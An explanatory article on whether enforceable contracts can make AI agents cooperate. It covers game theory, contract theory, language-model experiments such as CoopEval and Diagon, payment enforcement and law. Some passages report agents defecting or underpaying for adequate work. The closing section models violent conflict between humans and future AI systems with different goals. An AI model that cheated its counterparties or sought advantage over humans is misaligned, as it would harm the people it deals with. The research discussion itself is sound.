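# The limits of contracts as a means of cooperation between AI agents

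## What a contract between AI agents is

A contract between AI agents is an agreement that the agents make for different people or firms, and that an outside party or program can enforce. An AI agent here means a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as buying, selling or delegating with little supervision. Suppose a retailer wants 100,000 customer reviews cleared of duplicates and garbled text, and each labeled by topic and tone. Its purchasing agent finds a data company whose own agent sells this work, and the two agents agree on a price of $8,000, a deadline and a way of testing the result. The retailer and the data company are the principals, the parties the agents act for. A principal can also be another AI agent, when one agent passes work on to the next. The enforcer, which carries out the terms, can be a court, the platform where the agents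 met, an arbitrator, or a program that holds the money and releases it when the work passes a test.

Suppose the clean dataset is worth $10,000 to the retailer and careful work costs the data company $6,000. The deal's surplus, the total value it creates for all parties minus its costs, is then $4,000. The price only determines how the two sides split this surplus, and at $8,000 each gets half. Each side also has an outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Suppose the retailer's own staff could do a rougher job worth $1,000 after wages, and the data company could earn $500 from other work in the same time. The retailer's agent should then refuse any price above $9,000, and the data company's agent should refuse any price below $6,500.

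### The dilemma, and what a contract changes

Agreeing on a price is the easy part. Imagine that the two agents swap money for files at the same moment, and that neither can check what it is getting until afterwards. The retailer's agent can pay or withhold. The data company's agent can send careful labels or random ones, which cost almost nothing to make and are worth nothing. The gains, in thousands of dollars with the retailer's first, are these:

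| | Careful labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer pays** | 2, 2 | −8, 8 |
| **Retailer withholds** | 10, −6 | 0, 0 |

Regardless of what the other does, the retailer is $8,000 better off withholding, and the data company is $6,000 better off sending random labels. So both cheat and end with nothing, although an honest exchange would have given them $2,000 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. Agents that foresee this will not trade. They fall back on their outside options, which are worth $1,500 together, and lose $2,500 of possible gain.

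A contract changes the payoffs in the table. Suppose both agents sign terms under which the enforcer fines a cheating party $9,000. A retailer that withholds payment for careful labels now ends with $1,000, instead of the $2,000 it would get by paying. A data company that sends random labels to a paying customer loses $1,000 instead of gaining $2,000. Cheating is now also the worse choice when the other party cheats. The fine has to be above $8,000 to hold the retailer to the deal and above $6,000 to hold the data company. If both keep to the terms, nobody pays the fine, so the honest outcome is still worth $2,000 to each. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* (Schmidt, 2017) describes the ideal contract in the same way, with a penalty for deviating that is large enough to make everybody honour the terms.

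Most deals happen in steps. Suppose the data company's agent first decides whether to do the work, and the retailer's agent decides whether to pay once it has the files. Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last decision. Without a contract, the retailer keeps $10,000 if it withholds payment and only $2,000 if it pays, so it withholds. The data company's agent anticipates this, expects to lose $6,000 if it does the work, and turns the job down. These two strategies (turn the job down; withhold payment if files ever arrive) form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every party does the best it can at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

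With the $9,000 fine restored, a retailer that has received the files does better to pay, so the data company accepts the job. The old pair of strategies, in which the data company refuses the job and the retailer plans to withhold payment, is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party could gain by changing its own strategy alone. The retailer loses nothing by planning to withhold payment if the data company refuses the job, and the data company is right to refuse if the retailer plans to withhold payment. Subgame perfection is a stricter test that rules out this pair, because a retailer that actually received the files would abandon its plan and pay.

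### Promises, instructions and spending limits

Without an enforcer, a contract is only a promise. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built an experimental market that combines enforced contracts with promises. Twenty-five agents running on five language models hired each other for tasks such as coding, data queries and document work. The contract guaranteed the hired agent half of the agreed price. The hiring agent then reviewed the work and chose how much of the other half to pay. Of the work that was adequate by an objective score, 14% earned less than 95% of the agreed price. So hiring agents mostly paid the discretionary half for adequate work, in a market where agents could see one another's payment records. It is hard to say how much of the underpayment was dishonest, because the hiring agents did not see the score and were poor judges of middling work.

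A principal gives instructions to its own agent, such as to pay no more than $9,000 and to insist on delivery by Friday. The data company has no claim under these instructions, and the retailer can change them at will.

An authorisation rule is easier to mistake for a contract, because a bank or card network enforces it. It limits the payments an agent can make, for instance to approved suppliers and up to $10,000. Much current discussion of buying by AI agents concerns such rules. The payments news site PYMNTS, in *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026), says the main obstacle is giving software permission to spend without also permitting expensive mistakes. It reports the view of Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that trade between businesses may suit AI agents because explicit rules already tend to govern such purchases. Those rules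 protect the retailer from its own agent, but they don't help a data company that has delivered good labels and is waiting to be paid.

### What the parties can see and what they can prove

An enforcer can act only on what someone can prove to it. Economists call a fact observable if the parties know it, and verifiable if it can be proved to the enforcer, so that a contract can depend on it. In the dataset deal, the verifiable facts include the number of rows, the time of delivery, and the share of labels that match a sample of 500 reviews that both sides labelled beforehand and lodged with the enforcer.

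Careless labelling is harder to prove when the reviews are sarcastic. Several thousand reviews praise a product in terms that any regular customer would read as a complaint, and their labels look like guesses. The retailer's agent can tell that they are, and so can the data company's agent, which has the record of how little time went into them. But competent labellers disagree about tone, and an arbitrator unfamiliar with how these customers write cannot tell a careless label from a defensible one.

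Blame can be just as hard to prove. Six weeks later, the software that the retailer trained on the data performs badly. Both agents know the cause, because they saw at the handover that the retailer's own files had arrived with the star ratings scrambled. But neither can prove it, because nobody kept a sealed copy and each side could have edited its own logs.

Some facts are visible to only one party. Only the data company can see whether it ran a strong model over the reviews or a cheap one. Liu and colleagues built this into their market, where the hired agent chose the model and how much reasoning to use, and the buyer saw only the result. The temptation to take less care or effort when this cannot be verified is called moral hazard. The usual remedy is to pay for results, for example $8,000 if 95% of the sample labels match and nothing otherwise. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for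 Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) defines a contract as this kind of payment rule: it sets one payment to the hired party for each possible outcome, and the hired party is free to turn it down.

A contract can also fail to cover an event. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a complete contract as one in which "everything that can ever happen is written into the contract". Moral hazard can arise even under a complete contract, because a payment rule may cover every outcome while the effort behind it stays hidden. An incomplete contract has no usable term for some relevant event or action. Halfway through the labelling, a regulator might order the retailer to delete every review by a minor, and the agents may not have agreed who pays for the labels already made. A clause requiring "reasonable quality" leaves a similar gap if the enforcer is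 a simple program that cannot apply it. In Hart's example, a power plant that needs pure coal buys it under a long contract. Coal has many possible impurities, and ten years later the one that matters turns out to be ash, which the contract does not mention.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, list the reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts: the difficulty of foreseeing events, the cost of writing many terms and the cost of having a court enforce them. AI agents could plausibly draft a thousand clauses for very little money, but it is much less clear that they would make events easier to foresee or terms cheaper to enforce in court.

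Three traditions in economics deal with these problems. Contract theory, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes in *Contract Theory* (2016), is the study of how to design terms, especially payments, for parties whose interests conflict and whose actions are hard to observe. Property-rights theory, developed by Hart with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, is about who should own an asset, given that the owner decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Transaction-cost theory, which goes back to Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, compares the cost of dealing through a market with the cost of doing the same work inside one firm. Klein (2013) notes in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* that this theory tends to attribute gaps in contracts to bounded rationality, the limits on what people can foresee and work out.

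### An agent's own principal and the other side

The retailer has something like a contract with its own purchasing agent too. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) write that a designer cannot specify everything it wants from an AI system, just as a firm cannot write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what goals the system is pursuing. Payment by results is also possible here. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a marketing agent whose provider is paid according to profit or audience engagement, instead of charging by subscription or by the amount of text processed, as providers mostly do now.

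Cooperation between agents of different principals depends on the other contract, the one between the retailer's side and the data company's. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, writes that the people who deploy agents remain legally responsible for what the agents do. A principal's dealings with its own agent matter to the outside contract because they shape the bargain.

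Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this effect. For a week in December 2025, the company let agents running on its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees, who had no say once the bargaining began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to exchange the goods. The company also ran three parallel versions of the market for study only, and in two of the four runs it mixed a stronger and a weaker model. Among items that sold at least twice over the four runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price across all sales was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices. The experiment is informative about bargaining, but it was a very mild test of enforcement because the parties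 were colleagues who had to meet in person.

Principals may also choose an agent's character to gain an advantage in bargaining. Hadfield and Koh point out that a principal often gains from using an agent that is less desperate to agree than the principal is. If every principal does this, deals that would have created a surplus may fall through.

### What agents trade now

Munday describes four steps of adoption that the card network Visa has proposed. In the first, an agent recommends products. In the second, it makes a payment that the user verifies. In the third, it pays under preset rules, such as renewing a service when usage reaches a threshold. In the fourth, it runs a whole purchase, including its dealings with other agents. Munday places the fourth step in the future, and the industry is building towards it. PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to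 Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) that Mastercard has formed partnerships with OpenAI and the Chinese technology company Tencent to make buying through agents more widely available.

Many of the purchases agents make directly from other software are small, such as a single query to a data service or some storage. Card networks are poorly suited to these purchases because a flat fee of $0.30 takes nearly all of a $0.31 payment (*The Web4 Agent Economy*, 2026). One alternative is x402, a protocol in which a server responds to an agent's request with a price, the agent pays in a digital token pegged to the dollar, and the server then fulfills the request.

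Estimates of this trade differ widely. *Hardening x402* (2026) cites a figure of $600 million a year as of early 2026. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base, the busier of the two blockchains it examined, over the 280 days to late June 2026. That is about 32 cents per payment and under $60 million a year. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, with one wallet paying itself or money circling in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within clusters of linked wallets. Trade between independent parties was between $0.19 million and $20.3 million, a wide range because a blockchain does not record who controls a wallet. The count excludes what agents buy by card, so it does not measure all buying by agents, but it does rule out the larger claims for x402.

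Purchases like these hardly need a contract. The agent pays first, but if the answer is bad, it has typically lost only a few cents and can go elsewhere. The dataset deal has more need of one, because it involves $8,000, a long wait and quality that is hard to judge. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine even more complex deals, such as one user's agent paying another's to give up a hotel booking that both users want. There is at least experimental evidence that delegating work brings worthwhile gains. In the market of Liu and colleagues, agents that hired each other produced 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task as agents that did all their own work, even with the underpayment.

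## When enforceable contracts produce cooperation

In the dataset deal, a $9,000 fine made honesty the better choice for both agents. The contract works just as well if the cheating agent pays the money to the one it cheated. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, contracts of this kind always lead to the best joint result. Real deals between AI agents often fail to meet those conditions.

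### A contract as a transfer

Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the row agent's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end with −2. Now suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to the other agent. If both defect, the two payments cancel out. The payoffs become:

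| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better for each agent whatever the other does. Both agents want to sign because each expects a payoff of −1 with the contract and −2 without it. Any transfer above 1, the gain from defecting, would also work.

The general version covers games with many steps. At each step, the current state and the agents' actions determine their rewards and the probability of each possible next state. A contract assigns every agent a payment, positive or negative, for each combination of state and actions, plus one payment on signing. The payments always sum to zero, so they only transfer value between agents. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the agents accept it. Otherwise they play the original game.

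The agents stay free to take any action, and only the rewards change. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, had earlier let learning agents form alliances through contracts about their future actions. Christoffersen and colleagues point out a weakness of committing to actions in a game called Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning brings no reward. No agent would sign a contract that only obliged it to clean, but it might well sign one that transferred reward to it from the agent eating the apples for each piece of waste it removed.

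### Why every equilibrium is the best one

According to the theorem, if the agents can propose any contract with transfers up to a certain size, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is jointly optimal, meaning that the agents' rewards add up to the largest possible total. The required size is R/(1 − γ), the most an agent could earn over the whole game, where R is the largest reward in a single step and γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. If γ is 0.99, the required size is a hundred times R.

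W is the largest possible total, and V is what a given agent gets without a contract. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Any agent can reject the proposal and get its V. So the proposer can never keep more than W minus the V of all the others.
2. There is a contract that gives the proposer exactly this much. It prescribes the plan that earns W and fines any agent that departs from the plan, so heavily that departing never pays. On signing, each of the others hands the proposer everything it stands to gain from the contract, which leaves it with its V.
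3. The others now have nothing to gain or lose by accepting, so they might refuse. But if they did, the proposer could win them over by leaving each a tiny amount more, and whatever amount it chose, half of that would also be enough. It would have no best offer, and an equilibrium requires one. So in equilibrium the others accept.
4. A contract that earns less than W in total can't give the proposer as much without pushing someone below its V, and that agent would reject it. The proposer therefore chooses a contract that earns W.

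In the prisoner's dilemma above, W and the other agent's V are both −2, so the proposer ends with 0 by charging the other agent 1 to sign. That is as much as the proposer could have made by defecting on a cooperator, and the other agent is no better off than if both had defected.

The dataset deal is equally lopsided. If the retailer's agent can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers $6,500. The data company then earns $500, the same as its outside option, and the retailer keeps the whole $2,500 that the deal adds. If the data company's agent makes the offer, the price is $9,000. Christoffersen and colleagues see no problem with such a split in many settings, such as when a fleet of robots has to coordinate on locations, but they call it clearly unfair in others. They suggest that a designer could limit the transfers, though this might reduce the combined payoff.

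A contract that fines agents for departing from the plan also needs a way to identify who departed. In general, this requires a record of every action by every agent. A simpler contract is enough if deviations are detectable, meaning that the next state always shows whether an agent departed from the plan, and which one. The contract then needs to refer only to the states before and after each move. With 100 states and four agents that have ten actions each, this cuts the number of cases the contract must cover from a million to 10,000. The dataset deal doesn't meet this condition, because careless labels and scrambled star ratings can leave the retailer with the same poorly performing software.

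The paper's experiments used small neural networks that learned by trial and error, and are now mostly of historical interest. Groups of two, four and eight agents played five games, including Cleanup and one in which cars had to let an ambulance through. The researchers wrote the contracts and left the agents to choose one number in them, such as the payment per piece of waste. In nearly every game, agents with contracts earned more in total than agents that trained separately without them. In the harder games, agents often failed to find good contracts with standard training, and did better after practising under randomly chosen ones.

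### What the theorem assumes

Most of the theorem's conditions are easy to overlook, because the model has them built in.

- Every transfer takes place. The contract alters an agent's reward directly, so there is no way to break it, and the agent always has enough to pay. A data company with $3,000 in its account could not pay a $9,000 penalty, and making any agreement binding on an AI agent is a problem of its own.
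- The terms can depend on everything that matters. In the dataset deal, the enforcer would have to know how much care went into labelling each sarcastic review.
- The agents can describe every possible state in advance. The regulator's order to delete reviews by minors would already be in the contract, with a payment attached.
- The agents sign before anyone has invested in the deal, and the terms stay in force to the end. Nobody can ask for a better price once the other side has committed itself.
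- The proposer knows what the others would get without a contract. A retailer's agent that guessed the data company's costs too low might offer $6,300 and lose a deal that both sides wanted.
- Only one agent makes proposals, and all the agents must accept. If several can propose at different times, an agent may steer events so that it would do better by rejecting the next proposal, and then charge more for its consent. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the total can then fall short of the best.

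The third step of the proof also assumes that an agent accepts any contract that would leave it better off. If all the agents vote at once, each may reject such a contract because it expects another to reject it, which would make its own vote irrelevant. It is then also an equilibrium, though an odd one, for every agent to reject the contract and defect. A platform could avoid this equilibrium by asking the agents to accept one after another, since the last agent asked knows that its vote decides the outcome.

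### Contracts between language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write, choose and follow such contracts under perfect enforcement. In four social dilemmas, it compared contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation.

The first dilemma was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three agents each decided whether to put a point into a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller received the lower price plus $2 and the other received the lower price minus $2, so each wanted to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one agent decided whether to invest with another, which decided whether to share the returns.

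The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. The researchers told the models to maximize their own points, and gave the actions neutral labels so that a model could not recognise a famous game by name. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

In the contract version, each model proposed a set of payments, the models voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal took effect if every player accepted it. The models held a similar vote on mediators. A mediator is a program that plays for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan they all know in advance, such as cooperating only if everyone has delegated. Under repetition, the same agents met repeatedly. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. In a fuller version,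 they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all agents defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate. The figures for single games are converted from the points in the paper.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
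| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Mediators** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |

With no mechanism, the models almost always defected, except for GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Contracts recovered 80% of what was at stake. Their lead over mediators comes mostly from the public goods game, and Tewolde and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4o and Qwen3, which often failed to delegate to the mediator. In the trust game, contracts did worse than simply repeating the game. The models found it harder to write a good contract there, and apart from Claude's, their proposals made cooperation an equilibrium only half to two thirds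 of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made contributing at least as good as holding back, whatever the other players did.

The last column shows what happens when higher-earning models spread. The calculation, called replicator dynamics, starts with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more against the current mix gain share and the others lose it, as if users kept switching to whichever agent made them more money. Without a mechanism, this removes the remaining cooperators, and the average falls to 0.02. With contracts, mediators or repetition, it removes the models that use the mechanism badly, and the average rises to almost 1. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the calculation for reputation, where partners change every round.

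This is encouraging because it suggests that competition between agents need not reduce cooperation once contracts are available. But the calculation changes only the shares of the six models, not their behavior, so it doesn't show how well the mechanisms would work against an agent built to exploit them.

The gains were also uneven. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, although its results varied widely between runs. In theory no agent accepts a contract that leaves it worse off than it would be without one. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

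All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The ranking of the mechanisms may not last, because contracts, mediators and repetition end up almost equal once the weaker models lose their share. The need for some mechanism seems more likely to last, because the newer models defected most consistently without one.

### Pledges that need no consent

In both of these studies, a contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. An agent can also bind only itself, with a promise such as "if you contribute, I will pay you $2". In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; final version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie studied what happens when each agent can make any such promises before play starts. They found that the outcome can be inefficient even though all promises are binding, everyone sees them, and nobody has private information.

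In the main example, two agents can each contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises of payment seem to solve it easily. If each agent promises to pay the other 2.1 for contributing, each does best by contributing. The payments cancel out, and each agent ends with 2.

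However, A can do better by rewriting its promise. Suppose it promises to hand back whatever B pays it, and also to pay B 1.1 if B contributes alone and 2.1 if both contribute. The payoffs are then:

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | −0.1, 4.1 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

B now contributes regardless of what A does, so A does best by contributing nothing. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total drops from 4 to 3. B could do the same to A. Each agent can secure almost 3 through its own promises, but together they can get at most 4. So whatever they have promised, at least one of them would gain by promising something else. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the failure to each agent using its promises to manipulate the other's behaviour to its own advantage.

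Whether unilateral side payments can achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that such payments cannot. In the dilemma of Christoffersen and colleagues, if each agent promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and neither agent can gain by changing its promise. The same promises work in *CoopEval*, whose dilemma is the same game with 3 points added to every payoff. They fail in Jackson and Wilkie's example because the first contribution raises the total payoff by 3 and the second by only 1, so an agent that gets the other to contribute alone can keep most of the gain. In the other two games, each cooperator adds the same amount to the total.

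Promises can even spoil a game that would have gone well. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes two drivers heading for each other. The best outcome is for the first to swerve and the second to go straight, which gives the first 1 and the second 2. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if this happens. That makes swerving so expensive that the first driver will certainly go straight, so the second has to swerve. The first driver then gets 2 and the second gets nothing. The first driver never has to pay the 20, because the outcome that would trigger the payment doesn't occur.

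Geffner and colleagues examine two remedies. The simpler one is to hold a vote after the agents make their promises, in which any agent can cancel all of them. They consider this unrealistic in most settings because it lets one party cancel another's binding contract. It may be more practical for AI agents on a shared platform, which could hold all promises as drafts until every agent confirms them.

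Geffner and colleagues propose letting agents make promises only in small steps, with a cap on each step, and continue only while everyone agrees. In one example, an agent stands to gain 10 from an action by which its partner loses 3. The agent promises its partner 1 unit in each of six rounds, so it ends with 4 and its partner with 3. If either departs from this pattern, the promises stop and both return to the original equilibrium, where they get nothing. The cap keeps each promise too small to upset that equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from certain borderline cases, this procedure can reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and is better for every agent than the original equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee such an outcome, since the agents may disagree about how to divide the gain.

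### Staying out of a group contract

Requiring consent solves the problem of hostile promises, but it also lets an agent decline to take part. The Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that if agreements are voluntary, each party first decides whether to join the bargaining, and only those who join then bargain with each other.

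Suppose five retailers share a product catalogue on a platform, and each could pay $3,500 to clean up its own part. A clean part is worth $1,000 to each retailer, so cleaning it creates $5,000 of value, but no retailer would do it alone. Their agents can sign an enforceable contract, and the signers will then agree on whatever is best for them as a group.

| Agents that sign | Gain per signer | Gain per outsider | Total |
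|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | $1,500 | – | $7,500 |
| **4** | $500 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| **3 or fewer** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Three signers would each lose $500 by cleaning their parts, so they do nothing. If four agents are going to sign, the fifth prefers to stay out, because it gets $4,000 as an outsider and only $1,500 as a signer. The four still sign, because each knows that the other three would do nothing without it. The result is four signers and one free-rider, and the group misses out on $1,500 of possible gain even though the enforcer does its job perfectly.

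The outcome can be much worse, because every agent would like to be the one left out. Suppose the five decide simultaneously and nothing determines which of them will be the free-rider. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike and some cleaning can occur, each signs with probability 4/9. At least four then sign only about 13% of the time, and the expected total is about $780. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, because one signature alone achieves nothing. Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes in their model that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and show that even very small transaction costs can eliminate the efficient one.

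One solution is to make the contract void unless all five agents sign. An agent that refuses then gets nothing instead of $4,000, so it signs and takes its $1,500. In the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, the rule that everyone must accept the contract likewise removes the incentive to refuse.

But if one agent refuses anyway, the other four can either let the contract lapse and get nothing, or sign a new one without the clause and gain $500 each. They will want to sign the new one, so an agent that foresees this can safely refuse the first contract and collect its $4,000. Like the retailer's plan to withhold payment for good files, the threat to call everything off fails because carrying it out would hurt those who made it. The clause works only if something stops the four from trying again, such as a platform that accepts one contract on the matter and no replacement.

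The clause is unnecessary if the group needs every member. If cleaning cost $4,500, four signers would lose $500 each by cleaning, so they would do nothing. All five would therefore sign and gain $500 each. The clause also has a practical weakness in larger groups. If 500 agents all have to accept, a single agent can block the deal for everyone because it is offline or its principal has no use for the catalogue.

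Later theory supports the distinction between pairs and groups. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem*, contracting between two parties is always efficient, whether or not they may stay out of the negotiations. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, every equilibrium they consider is inefficient in some situations. Excluding outsiders from the benefits is not always enough to prevent this. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which a party stays away while others pay for a shared facility, then negotiates access once it exists. A retailer could do this with a catalogue behind a paywall, because once the cleaning is done the owners would rather sell access cheaply than not at all.

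People seem to do somewhat better than the theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, an experiment based on Dixit and Olson's game, found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the model implies, especially when the groups were larger. There is no strong reason to expect the same of AI agents, given how readily the models in *CoopEval* defected when nothing deterred them.

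The high score for contracts in *CoopEval*'s public goods game is not evidence on this point. The contract required the consent of all three players, and two players contributing without the third would only have broken even, so they had no reason to go ahead alone. A fair test would need a group whose remaining members can still gain after one drops out, and would have to let them sign a new contract.

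## What can make an agreement binding on an AI agent

In the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues and in *CoopEval*, no agent could break a contract, because all payments were automatic. In the dataset deal, something has to make the retailer pay and the data company work carefully. This could be a court, a platform that holds the money, a program that moves funds, or a gate that checks each action before an agent can take it.

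### What each enforcer can do

A court enforces an agreement against the agents' principals, usually after something has gone wrong. If the data company sends random labels, the retailer can sue, and the court can order the company to pay from anything it owns. A judge can also interpret a vague clause such as "reasonable quality". But a lawsuit over $8,000 may cost more than it recovers, and the retailer has to find out which company was behind the agent and sue it somewhere it has assets.

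A platform can hold the retailer's $8,000 in escrow, taking it in advance and releasing it to the data company once the labels pass the test. The retailer then can't keep both the files and the money, and random labels earn the data company nothing instead of $8,000. This makes honest work the better choice without any fine. But the platform can only hand over or return what it holds. If late labels cost the retailer $20,000, the platform can't make up for that with an $8,000 refund unless it also holds a bond from the data company.

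A program on a blockchain, often called a smart contract, can do the same job without a company in the middle. The parties lock funds in the program, which pays out when a condition in its code is met. If the condition concerns something outside the blockchain, the program depends on a data feed, and whoever controls the feed controls the payment. If nobody can alter the code, the program may also protect the parties from later demands for a better price.

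A gate between an agent and its tools, such as its email and payment accounts, blocks forbidden actions instead of punishing them afterward. This matters when money cannot undo the harm, as with a leaked passport.

| | What it can compel | What it must be able to see | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Payment from the principal's assets | Evidence that the parties bring to it | The judge, and the other principal's ability to pay |
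| **Platform or escrow holder** | Payment or refund of money it holds, exclusion from the platform | Delivery and the result of a test | The platform |
| **Program that moves funds** | Transfer of funds locked in it | Data on the blockchain or from a feed | The code and the feed |
| **Gate** | No forbidden action runs, and money it holds goes where agreed | Every action that the contract covers | The gate's software and its description of what the tools do |

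### Whom the law binds when an AI agent signs

A court first has to decide whose contract it is. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), addresses this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has legal force only where a state enacts it. Under the model law, a court may not reject a contract merely because no human reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose actions the agent's count as, for instance under a platform's rules, the court follows that procedure. Otherwise, the actions count as those of the person who used the system to carry them out. A court can identify this person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The retailer would therefore answer for its agent's purchase even if nobody at the company knew about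 it.

The retailer would also answer for its agent's unexpected actions, with one exception that states can choose to include. Suppose the retailer's agent gets a digit wrong and offers $80,000 for the labels. The data company could not hold the retailer to the offer if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the data company knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. The exception is sensible for software as unpredictable as a language model, but it also gives a principal that regrets a deal a way to dispute it.

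The model law determines whose action it was and leaves the consequences to other law. Parties can settle some of these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems. The European Law Institute, for which the terms were written, had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

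An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the standard summary of American agency law, which requires both principal and agent to be persons, meaning a human being, an organisation, a government or another entity that can hold rights and duties. UNCITRAL likewise treats automated systems as tools with no legal personality. When one AI agent hires another, the law therefore has to trace the deal to a person or firm on each side.

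A court order against the AI agent itself would achieve nothing. The agent owns nothing that a court could collect, and even if it had money, a penalty might not deter it. Kolt argues that penalties deter people because they care about their money and freedom, and an AI agent need not care about either. Agents also often fail because they lack competence, which a fine does not fix.

Damages therefore have to work through the principal. A data company that pays for its agent's breaches has a reason to choose the agent well and keep it under control. An agent with no money of its own can still respond to the threat of damages if its principal has told it to protect the principal's money. Similarly, the models in *CoopEval* owned nothing but were told to maximize their points, and they cooperated far more once a contract deducted points for defection. The threat is weak if the principal is a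 shell company with $3,000 in the bank, or an anonymous wallet that no court can reach.

### Letting AI systems own property and sue

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits in their own name, as corporations do. The proposal is meant to prevent violent conflict between humans and future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have different goals.

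One model treats conflict between humans and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A contract not to attack would be useless, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after a breach.

Ordinary trade is different because a court can enforce the contracts. Having to pay damages makes cheating the worse choice, as the fine did in the dataset deal. Salib and Goldstein argue that billions of such exchanges would eventually be worth far more to both sides than anything they could seize by attacking. Under present law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and such contracts are at best unenforceable.

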